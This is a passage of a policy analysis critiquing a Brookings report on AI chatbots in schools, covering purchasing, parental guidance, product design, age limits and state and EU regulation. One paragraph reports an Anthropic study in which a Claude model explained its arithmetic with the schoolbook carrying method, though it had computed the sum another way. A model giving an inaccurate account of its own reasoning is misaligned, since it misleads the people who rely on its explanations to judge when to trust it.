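Recommendation 11 is the most practical for a district. Brookings advises districts to buy only products that have the strictest privacy settings on by default. A product should collect only the data it needs and let the school own and delete that data. A chatbot should also have safety features, such as alerts when a student seems to be in acute distress. Companies have reason to comply if a large district refuses to buy otherwise. A district with three schools has much less influence, but it benefits if the company changes the product for everyone.

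Brookings's criteria for child-friendly purchases are almost entirely about privacy and safety. None covers whether the product makes students do the work, which separated harmful tools from harmless ones in the trials of AI tutoring. A district could follow the whole list and still buy a secure chatbot that writes students' history essays for them. Brookings does point to other checklists, some of which require evidence that a product is effective. One of these comes from Imagine Learning, which itself sells educational software.

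Certification can save a district some of the work of vetting products. Digital Promise, the nonprofit that Jean-Claude Brizard leads, certifies products whose makers publish their privacy and security policies, document how they reduce bias, label AI-generated content and let teachers override AI decisions. These conditions are worthwhile, but a district still needs to know whether children learn more with the product. A teacher can quickly test this by spending ten minutes trying to get the product to do a student's homework.

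Brookings also recommends auditing every technology vendor and digital tool in use to find out what data each collects, where the data goes and who can see it. It calls this a "no regret" action, meaning it is useful however the future turns out. That description is fair, because a district with this information knows what to switch off if AI proves harmful and where to look after a data breach even if AI proves useful. New York is carrying out a review of this kind. An audit is a good first choice for a district that can afford only one project, because it doesn't depend on settling whether AI helps students learn.

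An audit would also help schools decide how to use the "on/off" switch for AI that Google plans to offer them, according to Education Week. If the switch controls all of Google's AI at once, a school couldn't keep a reading aid while turning off an essay writer, so it would need to know which features its teachers rely on before deciding.

### What families can do

Students also use chatbots at home, where the purchasing rules don't apply. For families, Brookings first suggests that schools include facts about AI in their regular messages to parents, and that students host a forum every three months to explain which tools the school uses, what happens to the data and how to opt out of sharing it. The messages will probably reach more people, since parents who work evenings will miss the forum.

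Brookings also wants safety guides to reach families through people and groups they already know, such as pediatricians' associations, religious leaders and sports coaches. It lists a guide from the Singapore government with checklists of privacy settings, topics to discuss with children and changes parents can make in their own behavior. Other guides on the list need more caution. The World Economic Forum's toolkit dates from 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, so it is unlikely to cover the chatbots children use now. Another guide comes from the Mexican branch of HP, which sells computers.

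A family can then agree on a plan for screen time that includes AI. Brookings recommends reviewing what children do online and discussing what long hours on a screen displace, such as sleep, exercise and time with friends. Minutes alone are a poor measure, because an hour with a tutor that makes a child solve equations is different from an hour with a companion that flatters the child. Brookings criticizes companies for counting time on a platform without regard to what happens there. A plan for a 13-year-old might instead require the child to try homework alone for 20 minutes before asking a chatbot, and ban chatbots from the bedroom at night.

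Parental controls can enforce part of such a plan. With some chatbots, parents can link their account to their child's, limit time and content, and get a message if the child's behavior suggests self-harm. Brookings calls these features "far from perfect" and cites no study of how many parents turn them on or whether they prevent harm. A teenager can get around them by opening a second account or borrowing a friend's phone. The controls probably work best for younger children, who have fewer ways to avoid them.

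Brookings also advises parents to talk with children about why a chatbot is not a companion in the way a friend is. K-12 Dive reports that 38 percent of students in the CDT survey said it was easier to talk to AI than to their parents. A parent who only says "it isn't real" probably won't persuade them, because they do feel comforted. Showing how the chatbot behaves may work better. Parent and child could each describe the same quarrel to it from their own side. If it agrees with both, the child will see that it tends to agree with whoever is typing. The parent can add that a friend sometimes needs something in return, and that the company behind the chatbot may earn more the longer the child uses it.

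This conversation can do harm if it goes badly. A lonely child who is told that their only confidant is fake may stop mentioning it. That child needs help finding someone else to talk to, which is harder than reading a safety guide and may require a teacher or counselor.

All of this adds to what parents already do. Brookings acknowledges that they have to raise children in a physical and a virtual world at once, and complains that many technology companies leave much of the responsibility for children's safety to busy families. At a June 2026 event, Winthrop said that two-thirds of parents in 2020 found raising children harder than it had been 20 years earlier, according to a transcript from the Brookings Institution (2026). That was before ChatGPT, so AI didn't cause the strain, but parents now have chatbots to supervise as well. In AI for Education's webinar *Best Practices for Building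 AI Awareness in Young Learners*, Winthrop said that every parent she had talked to was worried about how to protect and prepare their children.

The same complaint applies to Brookings's own advice. A parent who followed all of it would read the guides, attend the forums, negotiate a plan, review a teenager's conversations and set a good example with their own phone. Parents with flexible jobs and some knowledge of technology will manage more of this than parents who work nights. The poorest families may have the least time for it, though Pew's figures suggest they may also have the most heavy chatbot use to supervise.

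Some of the work belongs to parents. Only they can set an example at the dinner table, and they are often the first to notice that a child has stopped seeing friends. But choosing a safe privacy setting requires no knowledge of a particular child, so the company could do it once, before releasing the product. If ten million families each spent 15 minutes changing an unsafe setting instead, it would take them 2.5 million hours in total.

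## What the report asks of technology companies

Parents and teachers can set rules for using a chatbot, but only its maker can change how it responds to a homework question. In three recommendations on product design, the Brookings report asks companies to make tools that teach instead of tell (recommendation 3), design them with teachers, students and parents (recommendation 2), and stop designing for maximum use (recommendation 9).

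### Four ways to teach instead of telling

Brookings traces much of the problem to chatbots usually giving a complete answer in one step, which leaves the student with nothing to do. It suggests four ways companies can change this.

An AI tool with an "antagonistic" design challenges students instead of agreeing with them. It might ask a student who argues that Macbeth is a victim of the witches to explain why Macbeth arranges Banquo's murder without their help. This would counter sycophancy, but to be useful, the tool has to object more often to weak work than to good work. If it objects to everything, students can't tell from its objections whether their work is good, just as they couldn't from constant praise. A 12-year-old who has solved an equation correctly may abandon the answer because the tool questioned it.

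Progressive disclosure means showing the essential information first and adding more as the student progresses or asks for it. A geometry tutor might point out that two triangles share a side, then name the theorem, and only then write out the proof. But if students can get the next hint by asking, they can click through to the proof without thinking. Releasing each hint only after an attempt would be better, although students can make careless attempts too.

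Explainable AI shows how it reached its answer. In Brookings's example, a child asks an AI math tutor for 15 + 27. The tutor answers 42 and explains that it broke the problem into parts: 15 + 20 = 35, then 35 + 7 = 42.

In Brookings's example, the tutor chooses the method, does both additions and gives the answer, 42, so the child only has to read. Explaining a solution this way can be good teaching when a child has never seen a number split into tens and ones, provided the child then tries a problem like 26 + 38 alone. The example ends without giving the child a problem to try.

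Brookings also hopes that explanations will help students judge when to trust AI. A child can check the arithmetic in an explanation, but the model may have reached its answer another way. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, examined how one of the company's Claude models added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. That explanation could still teach a child to add, but it gives the child little help in judging when to trust the model.

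A tutor that teaches would ask for the child's first step. If the child adds 5 and 7 to get 12, writes down the 2, forgets the ten and answers 32, the tutor can ask what happened to the ten. In the version Brookings describes, the child sees the correct answer before making the mistake, so nobody finds out that the child would have forgotten the ten.

Brookings's remaining method, cognitive forcing functions, comes closest to this. These are features that make people stop and think before they get help. A writing tutor might ask students to name three things to improve in their essay before it gives feedback.

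### Do people accept being made to think?

For this method, Brookings cites *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos with 199 adults. Participants made decisions about food with advice from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to decide for themselves first, wait for the advice, or ask to see it. People in these groups were less likely to follow bad advice than those who saw the advice and explanation immediately. This is another reason to ask for the child's first step instead of explaining the whole sum.

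Participants disliked being made to think, and they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The designs also helped people more if they enjoyed mental effort, so in a school they might least help the students most tempted to copy.

The experiment measured adults' decisions and didn't test whether anyone learned. The closest evidence on students is from the trials of AI tutoring, where tools that withheld answers avoided harm but didn't always produce gains. In Tennessee, many students sent the tutor only an answer or "idk". A student who has to name three weaknesses in an essay to get feedback could similarly type "spelling, grammar, ending".

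The poor ratings also create a commercial problem. If one company makes its tutor more demanding, students can switch to an easier chatbot. A teacher can prevent this during a lesson, but students can still switch at home.

### Designing with teachers and students

Brookings wants technology companies to involve teachers, students and families while a product can still be changed. An engineer who works on educational AI told its researchers that companies' consultations with these groups were "superficial", and teachers complained that "AI is being done to us, not with us." Brookings suggests student councils that vet AI tools before a district buys them, and short "design sprints" in which students, teachers and developers test a tool together.

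Students would be especially good at showing how they would get around a tutor's safeguards. But if they share the preferences of the adults in the experiment, they may also ask for a less demanding tutor. Companies therefore need to measure what students learn from a design as well as ask what they think of it.

Brookings's best example of co-design is the National Education Lab AI (NOLAI) at Radboud University in the Netherlands, which the Dutch government is funding from 2022 to 2032. Teachers, school leaders, researchers and companies choose the research questions together, build prototypes, and try them in primary and secondary schools. Representatives of education, academia and business jointly oversee the lab, and academics take part throughout and evaluate the results.

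This arrangement gives a company less control over whether its product looks successful. Public money also makes it easier to drop a prototype that doesn't work, and ten years is long enough to follow students from one stage of school to the next. Brookings describes how the lab works but gives no results from it, so the case for copying it rests on its structure.

Co-design also includes work on languages that large companies neglect. Ghana NLP, which works on Ghanaian languages, adapted Google's BERT language model to Twi, and the Masakhane collective supports similar work across Africa. These projects matter because an AI tutor that misinterprets a child's language can't teach the child much. But BERT is built to analyze text rather than write it, so a model of this kind could tutor only as part of a larger system.

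### The teachers' academy and its funders

Brookings also lists the National Academy for AI Instruction as a place for co-design. The American Federation of Teachers (AFT), a union, runs this training center with $23 million from OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic. The academy aims to reach 400,000 teachers in five years, so the funding comes to about $58 per teacher. Brookings says the academy offers "two-way communication", but then describes teachers informing students about how companies develop AI. If that wording is right, teachers would be explaining the companies' decisions rather than influencing them.

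OpenAI's offer shows the funders' conflict of interest. In *Working with 400,000 teachers to shape the future of AI in schools* (2025), OpenAI pledged $10 million, including $2 million in engineering help, computing and technical guidance. It also promised teachers priority access to its technology and credits for building classroom tools with it. Robin Lake, who directs the Center on Reinventing Public Education, said in Fortune's *Why OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic are funding millions in teacher training* (2025) that such programs "are run by companies that have a stake". Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, agreed that teachers should be skeptical.

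The academy has some protection against this influence, because teachers do the training with limited help from developers. The influence may therefore affect the choice of session topics more than what trainers say. *Teachers Move Beyond AI Basics to More Sophisticated Instructional Uses* (Sparks, 2026) describes about 50 teachers who met in New York in March to build AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks. That topic suits companies that sell such tools.

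Training and free software can also cause customer capture, in which teachers come to depend on a company's product before their district has compared it with others. EdSurge's *Anthropic Introduces Claude for Teachers* (2026) calls the free product the latest effort by a technology giant "to win over educators and districts". OpenAI and Microsoft have programs for teachers too. A teacher who has spent a year building lessons in one of these systems will find it hard to leave, even for a better one. Introducing teachers to several tools, as the academy does, makes capture by one company less likely, but it doesn't help a teacher who would do better with none. One teacher at the March session had stopped using ChatGPT because of data privacy worries and switched to Claude, whose maker, like OpenAI, funds the academy.

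The union has criticized AI despite the money. In a May 2026 speech, its president, Randi Weingarten, called for a ban on student-facing AI in elementary school and on companion chatbots for children under 16, according to the AFT. The head of its New York City affiliate supports the city's moratorium.

The union has also won concessions from two of the funders. In September 2026, Microsoft signed a 30-page agreement with the academy that districts can add to their contracts. *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI* (Sparks, 2026) reports that the agreement bans AI companions and stops Microsoft from training its models on student data, except for some safety-related data. Schools also get notice of new features, control over them, and the right to take their data to another provider, which makes capture less likely. In November, Anthropic reached a similar agreement,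 which the AFT (2026) says makes safety and privacy standards enforceable in thousands of schools. OpenAI was still negotiating in September.

Josh Golin, who directs Fairplay, told Common Dreams that the Microsoft agreement puts an unfair burden on schools and does too little to keep children safe. He would prefer laws that apply to every company. The terms Sparks lists also don't require any tool to make students do their own work. Under those terms, Microsoft can use data on how students use its products to improve them, once it has removed identifying details. Sparks points out that AI can sometimes identify people from such data by combining small clues.

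### Time on a platform

Technology companies often judge a product by how long people use it, because computers record time automatically and more time usually means more advertising. Brookings cites an estimate that social media companies earned $11 billion in 2022 from advertisements shown to children under 18. A company that makes money this way earns about as much from an hour a teenager spends learning about self-harm as from an hour spent learning to cook.

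Time spent using a product can also fall because the product has improved. The leader of an educational technology company told the researchers that adding AI had nearly halved the time teachers needed to produce administrative reports. The company's board criticized the drop in use. If 100 teachers each cut their reporting time from four hours a month to just over two, the company would record almost 200 fewer hours of use a month, which the teachers could spend on other work.

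Less use can also be a bad sign. Students in Tennessee seldom wrote to their AI tutor, and it probably did little for them. When students stop opening a tutor, they may have mastered the material or given up. A company could find out which by testing whether they can solve similar problems without help a week later. This would cost more than counting minutes of use, and the result might be embarrassing, so companies are unlikely to do it unless buyers or investors ask.

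Brookings asks investors and funders to reward usefulness instead of engagement. It also suggests that students help choose default time limits, and that products refer students to a person when a task becomes too difficult, which would reduce their time on the platform.

### The 5Rights code and testing before release

For safety, Brookings recommends nine standards from the *Children and AI Design Code* of the 5Rights Foundation, which campaigns for children's rights online.

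| Standard | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Developmentally appropriate | The system suits children's needs at different ages, by design and by default |
| Lawful | It follows the law on such matters as privacy, discrimination and online content |
| Safe | It neither creates nor increases risks to children's well-being |
| Fair | It treats children and their data fairly |
| Reliable | It works as expected, even in unusual conditions, and people can take control |
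| Provide redress | Children can easily report a problem, appeal and reach a person |
| Transparent | Children and others can understand what it does and how it affects them |
| Accountable | A person or organization is responsible at every stage |
| Uphold rights | It puts children's best interests first and respects their views |

Some of these are easy to check. For example, an inspector can see whether a child can appeal without logging in, as the code requires. The safety standard is much harder to apply, because almost any product that lets children communicate creates some risk. Companies need to know how much risk is acceptable and how to measure it.

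Like Brookings's criteria for buying technology, the code has no separate standard for learning. A chatbot that writes essays arguably fails the first standard, since it doesn't suit children who are still learning to write, but a company could easily disagree.

Brookings wants companies to test their products before release. User testing would show how people use a product under normal conditions. Technical and ethical checks would cover harmful content and overuse, and in red teaming, experts would attack the system to find its weaknesses. The same list includes parental controls, which are a feature rather than a test.

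The plain chatbot in the Turkish trial might have passed all of this, because its harm appeared only when students took an exam without it. Companies that sell tools for schoolwork should also test students without the tool. They could do this with a few classes in a month.

One proposed check, for signs that a child is withdrawing from other people, requires a company to monitor the child's conversations. This conflicts with Brookings's advice that products for schools should collect as little data as possible. A company could limit the conflict by looking only for signs of acute danger and deleting everything else quickly.

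### Learning modes

Companies had begun to offer versions of "teach, not tell" before Brookings published its report. OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT in July 2025, and Google introduced Guided Learning in Gemini the following month. Both use questions to lead students toward an answer. In November 2026, Google began adding Guided Learning to Google Classroom, its platform for assignments, worldwide. It is also testing the feature in Google Search at some American schools, according to *Google rolls out Guided Learning AI tool to schools worldwide* (Rojas, 2026).

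Each of these modes does much of what recommendation 3 calls for, as long as students stay in it. Guided Learning was also the tool used in the Sierra Leone trial, where students gained when teachers built lessons around it. But Google's *AI and learning* describes it as a path that people "can choose", and testers for Common Sense Media's *What to Know About Google Turning On Gemini for Schools* found that it was easy to switch off and would even write full essays when asked.

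An optional tutoring mode helps students who already want to learn. For students who want a shortcut, teachers need to be able to lock the mode for a particular assignment, and the tutor needs to keep refusing to write the essay even when they insist. The lock wouldn't affect students' personal accounts, but it would make the school's own tool consistent with the assignment.

Google's search engine undoes some of this work. Education Week (2026) reported in July that Google's AI Mode answered every homework question from testers posing as children. Google told PBS News in *Google's AI search features pose unacceptable risk to children, new report finds* that the wider set of tests used "contrived queries" unlike the way people search. That may be true of some of the questions, but it is not unusual for a child to ask for help with homework. The tests did not measure how often children ask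 AI Mode homework questions.

### Age limits and parental controls

Companies set different minimum ages for using their chatbots. In August 2025, OpenAI barred children under 13 from ChatGPT and required older teenagers to have a parent's permission, while Anthropic limited Claude to adults, according to Axios' *Confusing school AI policies leave families guessing* (2025).

OpenAI announced in September 2025 that it was building software to estimate whether a user was under 18, and that it would treat users as minors when their age was in doubt. This fits the 5Rights standard of protecting children by default. Mistaking an adult for a teenager inconveniences the adult, which is less serious than leaving a teenager unprotected.

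The company also released parental controls that month, but parents have to set them up. Age checks and parental controls mainly address recommendation 9. They do little for recommendation 3, because ChatGPT can still write a student's essay after correctly identifying the student as a 15-year-old.

Schools have even less control over these personal accounts. Jiang (2026) reports in *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students* that the version of ChatGPT for teenagers, released in August 2026, doesn't run through district accounts. Microsoft's Copilot does, but it is off by default, and districts can turn it on only for students aged 13 or older. Anthropic's *Claude for Teachers* keeps the company's minimum age of 18.

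Google moved in the opposite direction in August 2026, when it opened Gemini in Google Classroom to students of every age. This made it the only chatbot available to all K-12 students. It appeared only in districts that had already given students access to Gemini or a related product, so Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media was a little too strong in saying that the rollout "defaults to adoption rather than permission". But those districts had made that decision under different rules, and one Ohio principal learned of the change from the news.

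Common Sense Media found that the school version of Gemini treats a sixth grader and a high school senior the same. Gemini also missed signs of psychosis and mania, and administrators can't stop students from discussing their mental health with it. By these results, Gemini falls short of the code's first standard.

### Google's switch for schools

On November 3, three months after opening Gemini to younger students, Google announced stricter controls in *Designing responsible AI for learning* (Phillips, 2026). Gemini and Google Search will be "entirely off" for K-12 accounts until a school administrator turns them on (quoted in Schwartz, 2026, *Google To Turn Off Google Search For K-12 Schools*). McNeal expects the change next year (2026, *Google is making it harder for schools to say no to AI*). Google will start in the United States but has not set a date (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Google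 To Turn Off its AI Tools For School Children By Default*).

Turning these products off by default is an improvement. It gives schools time to train teachers and consult parents, and a district that does nothing will no longer end up with a chatbot. Google now asks schools first instead of assuming they agree, as Brookings's recommendations imply it should.

Google later explained that schools can turn off the Gemini chatbot and keep Search, but cannot have Search without its AI features, as *Google clarifies school AI policy, but dispute over student searches remains* (2026) reports. A school that wants students to look up the causes of the First World War and read the sources themselves has to accept a tool that will also write the answer. If it refuses, students who try to search will see a message that Search is unavailable.

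Los Angeles would have to give up Google Search or make an exception to its moratorium. It could switch to another search engine, but many American schools use Google's laptops and software for almost everything else. Students could also search on their phones, where the school can't control which AI features they see.

Google could solve most of this by offering schools a version of Search without AI. If it keeps AI in Search, it could make Guided Learning the only mode for student accounts and test whether students can get it to do their homework by insisting.

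## What the report asks of governments and funders

In recommendation 10 of the March brief, Brookings asks governments to regulate educational AI. One reason to put some rules into law is that a company can quickly tighten or loosen its own. Google reversed its policy on Gemini in schools within about three months. Recommendation 8 covers paying for AI where schools can't afford it, and recommendation 4 covers research on how children learn and develop in a world with AI.

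### One chatbot under six kinds of rule

Brookings offers governments six ways to regulate, which differ in who has to act and when. Suppose a company sells a chatbot that helps 11- to 17-year-olds with homework and also has a companion mode, which remembers what students confide in it and chats with them in the evening.

| Approach | Who must act, and when | Effect on the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
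| Coordination across government | Ministries, before and after they write rules | One national body makes sure that education, health and privacy rules agree |
| Regulation by design | The developer, while building the product | Code could keep the companion mode off in children's accounts |
| AI-specific law | The developer, mostly before sale | Its duties depend on what schools use it for |
| Independent audits | An outside auditor, before or after a school buys it | Schools could lose federal money by using it unaudited |
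| Duty of care | The company, for as long as it offers the product | The company is liable for harm it could have foreseen |
| Data-sovereignty law | The company, before it operates in a country | It has to store students' conversations there |

Coordination prevents contradictions, such as an education ministry approving a chatbot for algebra while a health ministry warns parents about its companion mode. A rule is still needed to make the chatbot's maker change the product.

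Under regulation by design, developers translate legal requirements into code. Brookings cites the privacy protections that companies built into their products because of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. The method suits requirements that a programmer can state exactly, such as deleting conversations after 30 days. "Teach, not tell" is harder to put into code, because the program would have to recognize when a student has made a genuine attempt.

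Brookings suggests that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US federal agency, could set minimum safety standards and oversee audits. The institute is not a regulator, so the pressure on schools and companies would have to come from elsewhere. Congress could bar schools that receive federal funds from buying unaudited AI, or pay districts extra for choosing audited products. Brookings also lists withholding money from districts that had problems with an unaudited system. This is the worst of its options, because it would take money from a district whose students had just been harmed.

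Another option is a safe harbor, which would protect the makers of audited tools from some legal claims and so give them a strong reason to submit to audits. The protection should end if the company rewrites the companion mode after the audit. None of these measures would apply to the same chatbot on a student's own phone, since no school bought it.

Data-sovereignty laws are mainly for countries whose citizens use AI run by foreign companies. Brookings names India, Nigeria, Vietnam and South Africa as examples, and contrasts local systems with services subject to the American CLOUD Act. Its source for this contrast is Broadcom, which sells software for running private cloud systems. The act lets American authorities demand data that an American company controls, wherever it is stored, so moving an American company's chatbot to servers in Lagos would not protect its data from such demands.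 Local storage also doesn't change what a chatbot says, so an AI companion could flatter a child just as much.

### The EU AI Act and education

Brookings recommends the EU AI Act as a model of AI-specific law. The act sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk, from minimal to unacceptable, and bans the unacceptable ones. Brookings counts eight banned practices, which was correct in March. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law, now lists nine. The newest ban, on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, took effect on December 2, 2026.

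One of the older bans covers emotion recognition in schools. The homework chatbot would probably be illegal if it judged a student's mood from their face or voice in class. But the act treats emotion recognition as a form of biometrics, so the ban probably doesn't cover a companion that infers sadness from typed messages. Separate bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities might apply in an extreme case.

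The next level, high risk, includes four uses in education, listed in *Annex III* as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu: deciding who gets into a school, evaluating what students have learned, assessing what level of education someone should receive, and watching for cheating during tests. Developers have to show that these systems meet the act's requirements.

In examples from the European Commission's *Education and vocational training*, a tool that corrects students' pronunciation, and whose results only the students use, is not high-risk. A learning assistant is high-risk if it produces reports at the end of each unit that help the teacher decide on grades. The homework chatbot would therefore become high-risk if it sent such reports, but not if it only gave students hints or wrote their essays for them.

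This makes sense in a law about unfair decisions, since a student can lose a university place over a wrong grade. But it means the act's strictest requirements for schools have little to do with Brookings's main worry, that students will stop thinking for themselves.

Those requirements are also not yet in force, because an amendment postponed the date they apply to education from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. The amendment took effect on July 27, six days before the original deadline, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026. The Commission's guidance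 on what counts as high-risk, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), came out in May, less than three months before companies were originally due to comply.

Brookings praises purpose-built laws for setting binding requirements "from the outset". Europe's experience suggests that lawmakers also need to have the technical details ready. Some of the EU AI Act's duties did take effect on time. According to the law firm COBALT, the act's transparency rules have applied since August 2, so a company has to make clear to a child that an AI companion is a machine.

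### Vermont's law and North Carolina's bill

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. It suits companion chatbots because lawmakers don't have to predict every harmful feature. Brookings credits the United Kingdom with pioneering this approach for technology companies in 2020. The government set out its plans that year, but Parliament did not pass the Online Safety Act until 2023.

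Brookings also writes that several American states, including Vermont and North Carolina, have begun to apply such duties to AI companions. In early December 2026, neither Vermont nor North Carolina had such a duty in force.

The Vermont Legislature's *Vermont Age-Appropriate Design Code Act* (2025), or Act 63, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It bars companies from using a minor's personal data or designing products in ways that result in reasonably foreseeable emotional distress, compulsive use or discrimination. Brookings describes the first two harms accurately but omits an important exception. Under the act, "the content of the media viewed by a covered minor" can't establish any of these harms.

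The exception could decide a case about the companion mode. Suppose the chatbot tells a lonely student that their friends don't deserve them, and the student becomes severely distressed. The company could argue that the chatbot's reply was content. The state could answer that the harm came from designing a companion that flatters its users and remembers their secrets. Lawmakers presumably wrote the exception with videos and posts in mind, so a court may have to decide whether a chatbot's reply is "media".

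The homework mode would be easier to defend. A student whose chatbot writes every essay may learn very little, but learning little is not distress or discrimination, and the student's use is compulsive only if they can't stop.

Some companies may fall outside the law. According to Downs Rachlin Martin's *Vermont Age-Appropriate Design Code Act (S.69)*, a covered business must earn most of its revenue from online services, so a publisher that makes most of its money from printed textbooks could probably offer the same chatbot without owing the duty. Under the rules summarized in the Vermont Legislature's *An act relating to an age-appropriate design code*, covered companies must give minors' accounts the strictest privacy settings by default. If a product lets someone monitor a minor, such as a parent checking a child's companion chats, it must generally give the minor a conspicuous signal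 that they are being monitored.

The law may not survive in its present form. *NetChoice sues Vermont over age code law* (Sugue, 2026) reports that NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, sued in November to block it. NetChoice argues that the law violates free speech and would push websites to collect sensitive information from everyone to find out who is a minor. The privacy objection is stronger for the chatbot's personal accounts than for its school accounts, because a school already knows how old its students are.

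NetChoice also complains that the attorney general's final rules, published in October, leave companies unsure which age checks are good enough. The rules were apparently still changing about six weeks before companies had to comply, since another trade group was commenting on revised rules on November 19, according to *CCIA Urges More Time for Businesses to Comply with Vermont Age-Appropriate Design* (Jones, 2026).

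*NetChoice Destined to Lose New Lawsuits Against Vermont Age-Appropriate Design Code*, by the privacy group EPIC, predicts that the suit will fail because federal courts have repeatedly rejected NetChoice's arguments, but the record is more mixed. Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026) describes a March ruling in which an appeals court partly lifted a block on California's similar law. The judges found that NetChoice had not justified blocking the age-estimation requirement, but they left the ban on "dark patterns" (designs that manipulate users) blocked.

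Lawyers disagree about whether California's limits on using children's data, the part of the ruling closest to Vermont's duty, can take effect. Cooley writes that they remain blocked, while Loeb & Loeb writes in *Children's Online Privacy 2026* (2026) that they can take effect. South Carolina's design code has applied since February, and as of June Loeb & Loeb knew of no court order against it. Vermont is in a different federal circuit from both states, so its judges don't have to follow the California ruling.

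North Carolina's duty of loyalty, which Brookings describes as going further than Vermont's law, is only a bill, Senate Bill 624. It would require a chatbot company to put its users' interests first, including by not making them emotionally dependent. Wake Forest Law Review's *Paging Dr. Chatbot* (2026) still described the bill as a proposal in March. According to the North Carolina General Assembly's *Amendment House Bill 301* (2026), a state senator also drafted an amendment "to establish a duty of loyalty for generative AI chatbots", which would have been unnecessary if the state already had one.

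Even if the bill passed, it would not cover every school product. UNC School of Government's *Bill Summary for S 624 (2025-2026)* describes an exemption for chatbots that are solely for education or research and make no money from advertising or commercial use. A charity's free mathematics tutor would be exempt, but the homework chatbot would not, because the company sells it and its companion mode isn't solely educational.

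### Other chatbot laws and the federal challenge

California has gone further than either state in regulating companions directly. Since January 2026, SB 243 has required companies to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, that the companion isn't human and that they should take a break. Companies also need a procedure for responding when a user talks about suicide. The company in the example would have to add both to its companion mode, but a reminder every three hours wouldn't affect a student who chats for 40 minutes each night.

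Other states tried to regulate chatbots in 2026, often without success. Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, a tracker of state bills, records that Nebraska enacted a law to protect minors and that at least five bills failed in Missouri. In Tennessee, both houses passed a bill that would ban training chatbots to be manipulative. Virginia's Senate approved limits on emotional dependence for users of all ages, but Public Citizen reports that lawmakers carried the bill over to 2027.

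These measures concern AI companions and extreme harms much more than schoolwork. Ohio instead told every public school district to adopt an AI policy by July 2026. This leaves the difficult decisions to the districts, including whether students may use a chatbot for an essay.

The federal government has tried to limit state regulation of AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and calling for a federal law to override many of them. An executive order can't repeal Vermont's statute, but a lawsuit or an act of Congress could stop the state from enforcing it.

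The order also says that the proposed federal law should not override states' child-safety protections. That exemption would probably cover rules on companion chatbots, but it might not cover a state law requiring homework chatbots to hold back answers, because a court could see that as a rule about education rather than safety.

### Paying for results and for internet access

Under recommendation 8, governments and funders would help schools that can't afford AI. Brookings writes that cuts in foreign aid have put poorer countries further behind, and it sees private money as part of the solution. Technology companies already provide some funding. Google, for example, has committed $1 billion to AI education, training and research for American students. Brookings warns that such partnerships must not become a way to capture customers.

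African policymakers told the researchers that they favored build-operate-transfer contracts, in which a company builds a system, runs it for a fixed period, typically 30 years, and then gives it to the government. That period may suit a fiber-optic cable, but an AI tutor would be of little use to a government after 30 years. Brookings found it hard to identify such contracts in educational technology and notes that the transfer is usually the missing part.

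Results-based financing is more promising. A government or donor agrees to pay only if children reach a target, such as a certain gain in test scores. An investor pays for the teaching in advance, and an independent evaluator tests the children. If the children miss the target, the investor loses money.

Brookings gives the example of the Sierra Leone Education Innovation Challenge, a three-year, $18 million program in 325 public primary schools with about 134,000 children. Organizations such as Rising Academies and Save the Children work with the schools to improve reading and arithmetic, and their payments depend on verified learning. Second-year results showed statistically significant gains in mathematics and English.

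The program caps costs at $36 per child so that the government could afford to expand it, but $18 million divided among 134,000 children is about $134 each, or $45 a year over three years. Brookings doesn't explain the difference, which a government planning a similar program would need to understand. If the cap is annual, it would limit spending on the children to about $14.5 million, and the remaining $3.5 million may pay for evaluation and administration.

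The challenge isn't an AI program, although some of the organizations coach teachers through WhatsApp and text messages, and its results aren't evidence about chatbots. Its payment method would still be useful for AI, because a company would earn nothing for hours of use that taught children nothing. Payment would have to depend on tests that students take without AI, because a government that paid for practice scores would have rewarded the plain chatbot in the Turkish trial, which left students worse off on the exam. Even a good contract wouldn't account for harms that nobody tests for, such as a child's growing attachment to an AI companion.

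South Africa uses its power over telecommunications companies instead. Internet providers must give schools a discount of at least 50 percent, which also covers equipment, phone calls and technical support, and the government can fine those that refuse. Companies that recently obtained licenses to use radio frequencies must also connect more than 18,500 public schools. This duty matters because the discount helps only schools that can pay the rest of the bill.

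### Wider access to a risky technology

Brookings concludes that AI's risks overshadow its benefits but also asks for ways to give more children access to it, which seems inconsistent. Recommendation 8 is largely about connecting schools to the internet, although Brookings also relies on Jain and Stemper's finding that mobile internet harmed students. Connecting a school gives its students access to general chatbots as well as AI tutors.

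Brookings replies that poor schools will use AI anyway and will otherwise have only the free, less accurate versions. This is a good argument for helping schools that already use free chatbots to buy better ones, but a weaker one for introducing AI to schools that have none. More accurate chatbots also don't stop students from copying.

A stronger defense is that the verdict compares regular AI use with how children might otherwise learn. AI wouldn't take an Afghan girl's attention away from a teacher if she can't attend secondary school. A class of 60 with one untrained teacher may also gain more from an AI tutor, and lose less, than a well-staffed school in Connecticut.

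Funders could resolve most of the tension by paying for particular uses of AI instead of access in general. Brookings describes some suitable uses, such as running small language models on a school's devices without an internet connection. South Africa already hosts lessons for its national curriculum on government servers, where students can reach them for about two South African cents a day. A grant modeled on the Gemini trial in Sierra Leone, where students worked in pairs, would pay for half as many devices and spend some of the savings on training teachers. It should also fund extra help for weaker students, who gained least in that trial.

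### Testing AI like a drug

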